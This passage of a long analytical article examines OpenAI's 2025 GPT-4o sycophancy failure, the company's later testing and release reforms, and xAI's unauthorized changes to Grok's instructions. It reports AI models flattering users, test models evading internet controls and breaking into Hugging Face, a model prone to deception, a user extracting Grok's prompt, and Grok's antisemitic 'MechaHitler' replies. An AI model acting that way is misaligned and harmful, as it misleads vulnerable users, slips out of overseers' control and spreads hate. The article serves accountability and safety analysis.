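- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The totals are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.2, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66, so training makes frankness more likely. At 0.35, the flattering answer scores 0.705 and the frank one 0.66, so training makes flattery more likely. The main signal still gives the frank answer the higher score, but it has less weight in the total.

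With the same numbers, two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose one team adds the approval signal with a weight of 0.2. Another team adds a signal for how personal an answer feels, with a weight of 0.15, and it happens to give these two answers the same scores as the approval signal does. When each change is tested separately, the frank answer still scores higher. When both are in one model, their combined weight of 0.35 is enough for the flattering answer to score higher. Neither team's own test could have exposed the problem, so somebody had to test the combined model specifically for flattery.

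Real training involves far more answers and signals than this, and OpenAI has never published the weights. But the rough diagnosis seems sound, because the company's staff reached it twice, once in public and once in the internal investigation the Times described. The role of memory is less certain. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

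Willison, a software developer who follows these systems closely, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the thumbs data for a couple of years but seemed to be using it in this way for the first time. However, OpenAI's first account described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of shaping its models, so the new step may have been giving that feedback its own reward signal.

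### What each check was looking for

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

This is odd because OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Georgetown Law quotes a passage saying that a user who asks for criticism should get something like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had extensive evaluations for some other parts of the Spec, such as privacy and whose instructions the model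 should obey when they conflict, but it did not measure flattery.

The safety evaluations were the ones that could block a launch, and they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. With sycophancy, the user isn't malicious and is usually the person at risk. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health, which was more relevant to sycophancy, but it hasn't disclosed how the April update scored on those tests. It had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Red teaming and checks for catastrophic risks were for frontier models and risky new features, so the April update, the fifth to a model nearly a year old, probably didn't qualify.

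The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The users liked the new version. But the researchers had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a drop in those ratings would have been surprising. A short trial is also poorly suited to finding out whether people will tire of praise. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

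The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced model designers, who had the Model Spec in mind. Some of them reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Other people at OpenAI were studying the closely related problems of mirroring, where a model imitates its user, and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. One project had begun after the company launched a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024. Safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. They found that the voice made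 no difference, but that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

This makes frequent use an ambiguous sign of success, though it doesn't show that heavy use hurt anyone, since lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. The people reading the April A/B results would have been wise to keep that ambiguity in mind.

The decision-makers had good evaluation scores, positive signals from users and misgivings from a few experts. OpenAI wrote that it considered withholding the update but launched it because of the user signals, and it called this decision "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked with the model.

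### Earlier tests for sycophancy

The idea of testing models for flattery predated 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Anthropic also published sycophancy test sets that anyone could download.

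The basic test for sycophancy is to state an opinion, ask the model a question on the same subject, and check whether its answer shifts toward that opinion. Researchers have found such shifts on politics and philosophy, and even on mathematical statements that are plainly false. In 2023 Anthropic researchers also examined preference models, which predict which answers people will like and often supply a reward signal in training. They used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. According to Georgetown Law's summary, the preference models often favored a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake over an accurate one. This finding was directly relevant to any company planning to give more weight to what users like.

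Even so, running Anthropic's 2022 tests might not have stopped the April update. They measure agreement with stated views, but GPT-4o also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A model could answer factual questions correctly and still praise every business plan. OpenAI would have needed to write some new questions, but that isn't a large job. Tim Duffy, an independent developer, had published a sycophancy benchmark by the time the rollback was in the news.

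According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations when the update failed, and the company concluded that it had to speed them up. It is hard to blame the missing test on ignorance, because someone at OpenAI thought the test worth building, but the company didn't require it to be finished before the release.

### HH and GG

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the Times. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The article names things that OpenAI's reports leave vague.

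Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley said this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. Two years later, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. A company spokesperson defended it as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. That defense is reasonable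 but incomplete, because people also come back to things that flatter them.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its hands-on test of HH. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics outweighed the team's impressions when the company made its decision.

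The reporters also found that the version OpenAI restored after the failure was one that staff called GG, first released in late March. GG is very probably the update that OpenAI's release notes list under March 27 as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", since the date matches and the notes also announce improvements in technical problem-solving and coding. GG was sycophantic too, and Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates had covered it. OpenAI still restored it because going back to an earlier version would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding.

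OpenAI told the public that the restored version was "more balanced", which was presumably true compared with HH. But neither of the company's reports mentioned that GG had a milder form of the same fault, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the problem was over.

In March, Altman and other leaders had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to the new behavior. GG came out late in the month, so some of those emails may concern an even earlier version. OpenAI's investigations team was then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during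 conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't establish which version each person was using, or that the flattery caused the crises.

HH lasted less than a week because its flattery was ridiculous. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. Stewart was thinking of future models, but his remark fits GG fairly well, since GG flattered people less crudely, provoked no comparable backlash, and became the default again.

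### What the testers said

OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Six months later, employees said a team had objected to over-the-top validation and opened a channel to discuss it.

Both could be true. OpenAI was referring to what came up in hands-on testing, which might not include a complaint on Slack. Testers who disliked the gushing might also have recorded it as a problem with tone, which OpenAI admits some testers raised. The timing is uncertain too, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they mention the launch but give no date for the channel.

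It's also possible that OpenAI played down the warning. Launching was an understandable error if the experts reported only a vague unease, but if they reported that the model was sycophantic, the company knowingly released a model with a fault that went against its own Spec. OpenAI had an obvious reason to prefer the first version. The employees had an interest too, because their account makes Model Behavior look good, and the description of what felt off comes from a single member of that team. But three people confirmed the channel, and OpenAI admitted that staff had discussed the risk for some time, so it's unlikely that nobody had used the word "sycophancy" before the launch.

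None of this establishes what the people who approved the release had heard. They may have known about the channel, or they may have received a summary that described over-the-top validation as only "slightly off". It is also unclear who they were. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed who authorized the release as an open question, and the Times investigation didn't answer it. Turley oversaw the update, but no source identifies him as the final decision-maker. Documents may eventually settle the matter. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that in June 2026 New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects that included user engagement and sycophancy.

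### A gap or an overruled warning

The engineers who built the candidate models and set the reward signals had the most control over how GPT-4o behaved. Whoever edited the system prompt could reduce the flattery overnight but couldn't remove it. The product side also had influence, through Turley and the measures used to pick the best-looking candidate.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and had the duty to check it. Its testers worked from a document that included a rule against flattery. The team did the check and noticed the fault before launch, whereas at Google historical accuracy may have been nobody's job in particular.

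The Model Behavior team probably couldn't stop the release. OpenAI's May report said safety evaluations could block a launch and promised to treat behavior the same way in the future, which would hardly have been necessary if the team could already hold an update. This is an inference, since nobody has published the team's formal powers. The repair adds little evidence about them. On the Monday after the launch, the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and several of them examined HH's training to find the cause.

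By the definition used for these cases, OpenAI had an ownership gap. Model Behavior had the duty but not the authority, and the safety staff's tests could block a release but mostly covered other problems. The people in charge still heard about the problem. By OpenAI's own account, they knew that expert testers had doubts, considered holding the update because of those doubts, and released it anyway. That is much closer to overruling a warning than to missing a problem because neither team fully owned it.

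The return to GG supports this reading. By then Altman had publicly called both recent updates too sycophantic, so nobody could blame a missing test or an unclear warning. The company deliberately accepted some flattery in exchange for better math and coding, which may have been a defensible choice.

Georgetown Law puts more weight on OpenAI's shrinking investment in safety. The company had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts are evidence of the company's priorities, but they explain this failure less well, because the safety tests mostly covered other problems, such as whether the model would give bomb-making instructions, and running them for longer wouldn't have revealed the flattery.

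The missing test mattered more than the testers' lack of power to hold the release, because without it they had only an impression to set against the product team's numbers. The power to hold the release might not have helped for long, since the people above the testers trusted users' reactions more than experts' impressions and could have lifted the hold the same day. But somebody would have had to lift it, and a week's delay might have given Model Behavior time to write a crude test.

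## What OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o rollback

In the May 2 report that explained the failure, OpenAI also promised to change how it released models. Outsiders can check at least some of these promises:

1. OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch.
2. Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
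3. Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
4. Some models would go through an extra "alpha" trial with users who had volunteered.
5. OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Of the changes OpenAI promised, letting behavior problems block a launch would have mattered most in April. But OpenAI didn't say who would approve launches. It said it would adjust its safety review to cover behavior, which suggests that whoever ran that review would be able to stop a launch. The people who knew most about ChatGPT's tone, however, were on the Model Behavior team.

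OpenAI's promise of an alpha trial is the hardest to judge because the company said it planned to hold one "in some cases", so it could skip the trial for any particular model without breaking the promise.

### A score for flattery

OpenAI had a sycophancy test ready for its next major release, GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. The GPT-5 system card (the safety report OpenAI publishes with a major model) included sycophancy scores, where lower is better. On a fixed set of prompts resembling real conversations, the GPT-4o then in use scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052, and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

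Staff did this by adding a separate reward signal for sycophancy, so that flattering answers lost points during training. In the invented restaurant example, taking 0.1 off the flattering answer's score of 0.705 would have put it back below the frank answer's 0.66.

Training a model on a score makes that score less useful as a test, because the model may learn to avoid what the scorer penalizes and still be sycophantic. The A/B figures are somewhat reassuring because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI may well have used a similar scorer for them. The system card also gave no pass mark, and GPT-5 did well, so we can't tell from its launch whether OpenAI would have held it back over a bad score.

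Many users found GPT-5 cold. About a week after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer, a small change to tone much like the ones that had gone wrong in April. The company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

### Users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Altman had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these groups would be roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

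The estimates don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the figures a lot. But in March, its investigations team wasn't looking for users in distress at all.

The same post compared the GPT-5 released in August with an updated version from October, using conversations that staff had chosen for their difficulty. The figures are the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards:

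| Type of conversation | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |

People can disagree about whether an answer meets these standards. When clinicians judged a sample of answers, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In the August column, GPT-5 answered acceptably in only about a quarter of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania, even though OpenAI had just shown that it flattered people far less than GPT-4o. A low sycophancy score evidently didn't mean the model would respond well to someone who believed radio signals were coming through the walls.

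OpenAI then said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The GPT-5.1 system card included both that November. This is good evidence that OpenAI had widened its safety tests since April, though the company still hadn't said which results would stop a launch.

### The return of GPT-4o and "Code Orange"

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out. Around the same time, it published scores showing that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. Some users had become attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

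GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For more than nine months after the rollback, people could use a model that OpenAI knew was prone to flattery. There were reasons to allow this, since subscribers had asked for the model and losing it overnight might have hurt those most attached to it. But whatever rule OpenAI had adopted about personality blocking a launch didn't stop it from bringing back an old model with a known personality problem.

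The product team was also still under pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The reporters' sources were anonymous, but there were four of them, all employees with access to the company's Slack, and they were describing a written message, which is harder to misremember than a conversation.

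After the rollback, OpenAI changed its tests but not how it judged the product team. Daily return visits had helped HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April, to beat the other candidates. Six months later, the product team had a formal target for daily use, and its head was blaming the safer model for disappointing results. The target didn't require the team to make ChatGPT flatter people, since ChatGPT could also gain users by being faster or more accurate, and OpenAI released its improvements for users in distress in the same month.

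### Whether behavior has stopped a release

By 2026, OpenAI was most worried about how its models behaved as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In July, models it was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it called the model its most aligned, meaning the most reliable at doing what its developers intend, and reported a test based on that break-in. Staff gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they would go beyond what they were authorized to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while OpenAI reported 0% for Astra. The company's safety overview also reported improvements in everyday behavior, including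 fewer refusals of harmless requests and more consistent age limits for users under 18.

A perfect score on such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests staff had built after training and how one of them related to the training itself. It also added that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The amendment fits OpenAI's promise to explain known limitations, although that promise was about small updates and Astra was a major release.

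On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than previous models.

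Beaumont calls this a delay, while Jackson writes that OpenAI scrapped the release planned for October. The difference is small in practice, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It presumably thought it could correct the fault in post-training.

So OpenAI has held back at least one release over behavior, and deception was on its May 2025 list of problems that could block a launch. The decision came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so such a stunt would be unlikely to please them. He himself objected that no private company should be making such decisions alone.

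In 2025, OpenAI also promised to hold a release when the scores were good and only the testers had doubts. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't test this part of the promise, which is the most demanding, because the model had bad scores and its fault could have led to break-ins at other companies. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have held any release over tone or flattery.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to reduce risk and can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Court testimony is better evidence than a press statement, but it is unclear from the remark which models were involved or why the committee wanted a delay. The committee's name also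 suggests that it is more concerned with risks such as cyberattacks than with sycophancy.

### The Model Behavior team after 2025

OpenAI merged its independent Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training team in August 2025, four months after the rollback. According to TechBriefly (2025), Model Behavior would report to Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training. In the memo announcing the change, which TechCrunch saw, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. A spokesperson confirmed the move.

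Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it at the same time to start OAI Labs, a research group inside OpenAI set up to invent ways for people to collaborate with AI. No source suggests that the company was punishing her or the team for the April GPT-4o update.

AI News (2025) notes that the team's work included reducing sycophancy. That duty now belonged to the group that set the reward signals. This arrangement could well have helped in April, because testers inside Post Training might have questioned the thumbs-up signal before anyone trained a model on it. But a tester who wants to reject a model now has to persuade the manager whose group built it. None of the reports on the merger mentions a new power to hold a release.

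By 2026 the work had moved again, or at least been renamed. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* job notice lists a Personality & Model Behavior team within a larger team called Personal AGI, under post-training. According to the notice, the team is particularly interested in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave and in making models that feel "uniquely tailored" to each of them. Many people reward flattery from a chatbot even though they don't usually ask for it, so a team with this goal needs a good way to distinguish what users say they want from what they reward.

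Another job notice, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, advertises personality work on a separate team that trains agents for Codex, ChatGPT and other products. At least two teams were therefore shaping how OpenAI's models came across to people. The two notices describe the work OpenAI wanted done, but they don't establish which team would have the final say in a disagreement or be responsible for a fault in a model both had worked on.

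### Safety teams move into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Jain took over as interim head. Chen wrote in a memo to staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relies on Wired's reporting, contrasts this with critics' view that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

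Chen had given nearly the same reason for moving Model Behavior a year earlier. In both cases, OpenAI moved people who checked models closer to the people who made them, so that they could influence a model before it was finished. That makes sense as a response to April 2025, when the warning came late, but earlier involvement wouldn't necessarily have changed the minds of the people who overruled the warning.

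After the July change, Post Training and the safety teams were both in research, where Chen was the most senior executive, so a dispute between them over the model's personality probably wouldn't have to go to Altman. Disputes with the ChatGPT product team might still reach him.

Jain seems to have kept the job. A company spokesperson called her "our head of safety" in August, and Beaumont's report in late September gave her title as head of safety systems, without "interim". The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, but the company denied this to The Next Web and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

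### The release reviews of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) is the most recent public description of how the company decides on releases. OpenAI wrote it after tightening its rules in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It divides a model's life into three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. These details come from a long summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

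During research, staff train and test the model in isolation from the internet. OpenAI doesn't trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In the next stage, employees use the model for real work, such as in a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Filters block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

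Before public release, the company runs more alignment and safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers. Staff review any alarms the model set off while employees were using it. After release, investigators search for users who misuse the model for hacking or biological weapons, or who try to copy it.

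The internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. Any employee can propose publicly disclosing an incident. If people disagree, the advisory group decides.

The checks in 日本時事新聞's account all concern misuse, security or models that exceed their instructions, not tone, flattery or emotional reliance. That isn't conclusive, because a news summary can leave out smaller items and "alignment" is broad enough to include sycophancy. OpenAI made its commitment to test for emotional reliance in a different document, and nothing indicates that the company has dropped it. The post is about frontier risk, as its title indicates, so extensive coverage of personality would be surprising.

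Suppose OpenAI prepares another modest update to ChatGPT's default model, and the updated model praises every business plan it sees. It doesn't try to reach the internet, and it refuses to help with a virus. The Codex records are mostly programming work, where this flattery might appear as a few needless compliments. Employees who try the model find its praise slightly excessive. The update might not count as a frontier model, in which case these reviews wouldn't apply to it.

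OpenAI would be much more likely to catch a sycophantic update than it was in April 2025, because it now has a way to measure sycophancy. But if the sycophancy score were only slightly worse than before and the A/B results were excellent, someone would have to decide whether to hold the update, and OpenAI has not said publicly who would make that decision.

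## xAI, February to July 2025: three changes to Grok's instructions

Three times between February and July 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions reaching its chatbot, Grok, in a way that the company soon disowned. These changes caused the problems, whereas OpenAI's staff edited a system prompt in April 2025 to soften a fault that came from training.

People could talk with Grok privately, or they could tag @grok in a post on X, Musk's social network, and get a public reply. Many X users tagged Grok to settle arguments, so other people immediately saw anything odd in its replies.

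### February: sources for Grok to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February. Musk had promised a chatbot free of liberal bias, but when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok 3 put Donald Trump first. Staff quickly added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject and promised a permanent fix once they knew the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

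Within days, users found another new line in Grok's instructions. eWeek reported that one user had asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. These included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led engineering, confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that staff removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was never involved. Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users see Grok's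 prompts.

His account left it unclear whether anyone had reviewed the edit. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder also writes that the edit reportedly slipped through review before a larger update. Neither outlet cites anyone else, so both are probably reporting the same claim.

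The claim is compatible with the rest of what Babuschkin wrote. The employee could have put the line into a large batch of changes without mentioning it, and a reviewer could have skimmed the batch and approved it. But no outsider has seen the review record, and a cofounder defending his company would rather describe a failed review than admit there was none.

In *Grok Grok*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the employee did understand xAI's culture and had guessed what the bosses would want. He also suspected that Musk or another leader might have demanded an immediate fix, but there is no evidence of that. His first explanation is more plausible, because eWeek reports that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help. Mowshowitz also objected that if the employee really was too new to know the company's values, xAI shouldn't have let that person put a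 new prompt live alone, whatever the motive.

So a fairly new employee could change what Grok told the public. If Babuschkin was right about the reviewers, they had a duty to check the edit and presumably the power to refuse it, so the check failed but there was no ownership gap. If nobody had to check it, as De Kraker suspected, there was a gap. It's unclear whether reviewers were supposed to judge an edit's political slant or only whether the software would still run. xAI's engineers fixed the problem after users found it.

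### May 14: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, someone edited the @grok bot's prompt. For several hours that day, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in conversations about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a user who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. The bot also raised the topic with a user who had asked about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained, the bot apologized and then brought up South Africa again.

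Whoever made the edit probably didn't mean it to apply to baseball, but a model may follow a forceful instruction in its system prompt even when the conversation is about something unrelated. Google's rule about adding variety to pictures failed in a similar way because it included no exceptions.

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. Its code review process "was circumvented in this incident". The company then promised three things:

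1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that anyone could inspect them.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI didn't say who had made the edit. Many people suspected Musk, who comes from South Africa and often posts about violence against white people there. He had made several such posts the day after the incident. This is circumstantial evidence at best. An employee trying to please him could have written the same line, and so could one trying to embarrass him, though the second seems less likely. Grok itself printed what it presented as the edited prompt when the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked, but chatbots invent such text, as Platformer warned.

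On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. xAI blamed the same unauthorized change, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That may be right, because the text Grok gave Tufekci included an order to distrust mainstream narratives. But the South Africa replies had stopped the day before. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the prompts xAI published afterward also described the @grok bot as "extremely skeptical", so at least some of the skepticism was official.

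The answers to the four questions are less detailed here than for February. Someone with enough access to bypass review could change Grok's behavior, and xAI didn't say how many people had that access. Reviewers were supposed to check the edit and had formal authority to refuse it, but they could do neither because the edit never reached them. Reporters and users found the fault, and xAI's staff restored the old prompt.

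Publishing its prompts was a real concession by xAI, because few AI companies did so. But a prompt is only one way to change a chatbot. In April, The Decoder had found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even though xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. Someone could have altered the model's training or the software around it, and a published prompt would not reveal either change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when a user asked for openness about those methods too.

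### What outsiders could see in early July

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference, PolitiFact reported.

Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* reproduces an exchange in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. One user remarked that the published prompts hadn't changed. If the user was right, something else had changed, such as the sources Grok was searching, its training, or a prompt that xAI hadn't yet published.

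xAI changed Grok's public prompts on Sunday, July 6, at 4:01 p.m. Pacific time. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* in The Verge. Grok was still supposed to substantiate such claims. Wyatt Walls, an X user who had also publicized the February instruction, noted that a larger change around the same time had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Mowshowitz thought that removing those lines could explain some of what followed, since a bot that trusts individual X posts will repeat a lot of nonsense.

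xAI's changes to Grok's political answers were deliberate policy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes tests that the Times ran between May and July. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

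Someone who read the repository that Sunday could therefore have predicted a more combative and more conservative Grok, but praise for Hitler would have been much harder to predict. By Tuesday morning, journalists were writing about the rightward shift. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the new instructions and the complaints about them. When it appeared, at 7:53 a.m. in California, Grok had already been running for almost nine hours on instructions that weren't in the repository.

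### Sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI updated what it called an "upstream code path" for @grok, which is software that runs before the model and helps assemble its input. The update added old instructions that the company had stopped using, and these affected how the bot interpreted people's posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI gave late that Friday night.

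Polish users were among the first to notice the change, during the morning in Europe. When they asked Grok about their country's politicians, it replied with obscene abuse, according to *MechaHitler*, a video with a published transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The day before, Grok had answered similar questions with neutral facts.

At about 8 a.m. in California, an account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children. It was a troll account with a stolen photograph, and its owner had apparently chosen a Jewish-sounding name on purpose. Users tagged Grok, which called Steinberg a radical leftist and added an antisemitic catchphrase about her surname. Users asked what the phrase meant, and Grok explained it. When asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Screenshots spread, and more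 people tried to see what else they could get Grok to say. By the afternoon Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name it took from a user's reference to a video game. It had also written violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator on X.

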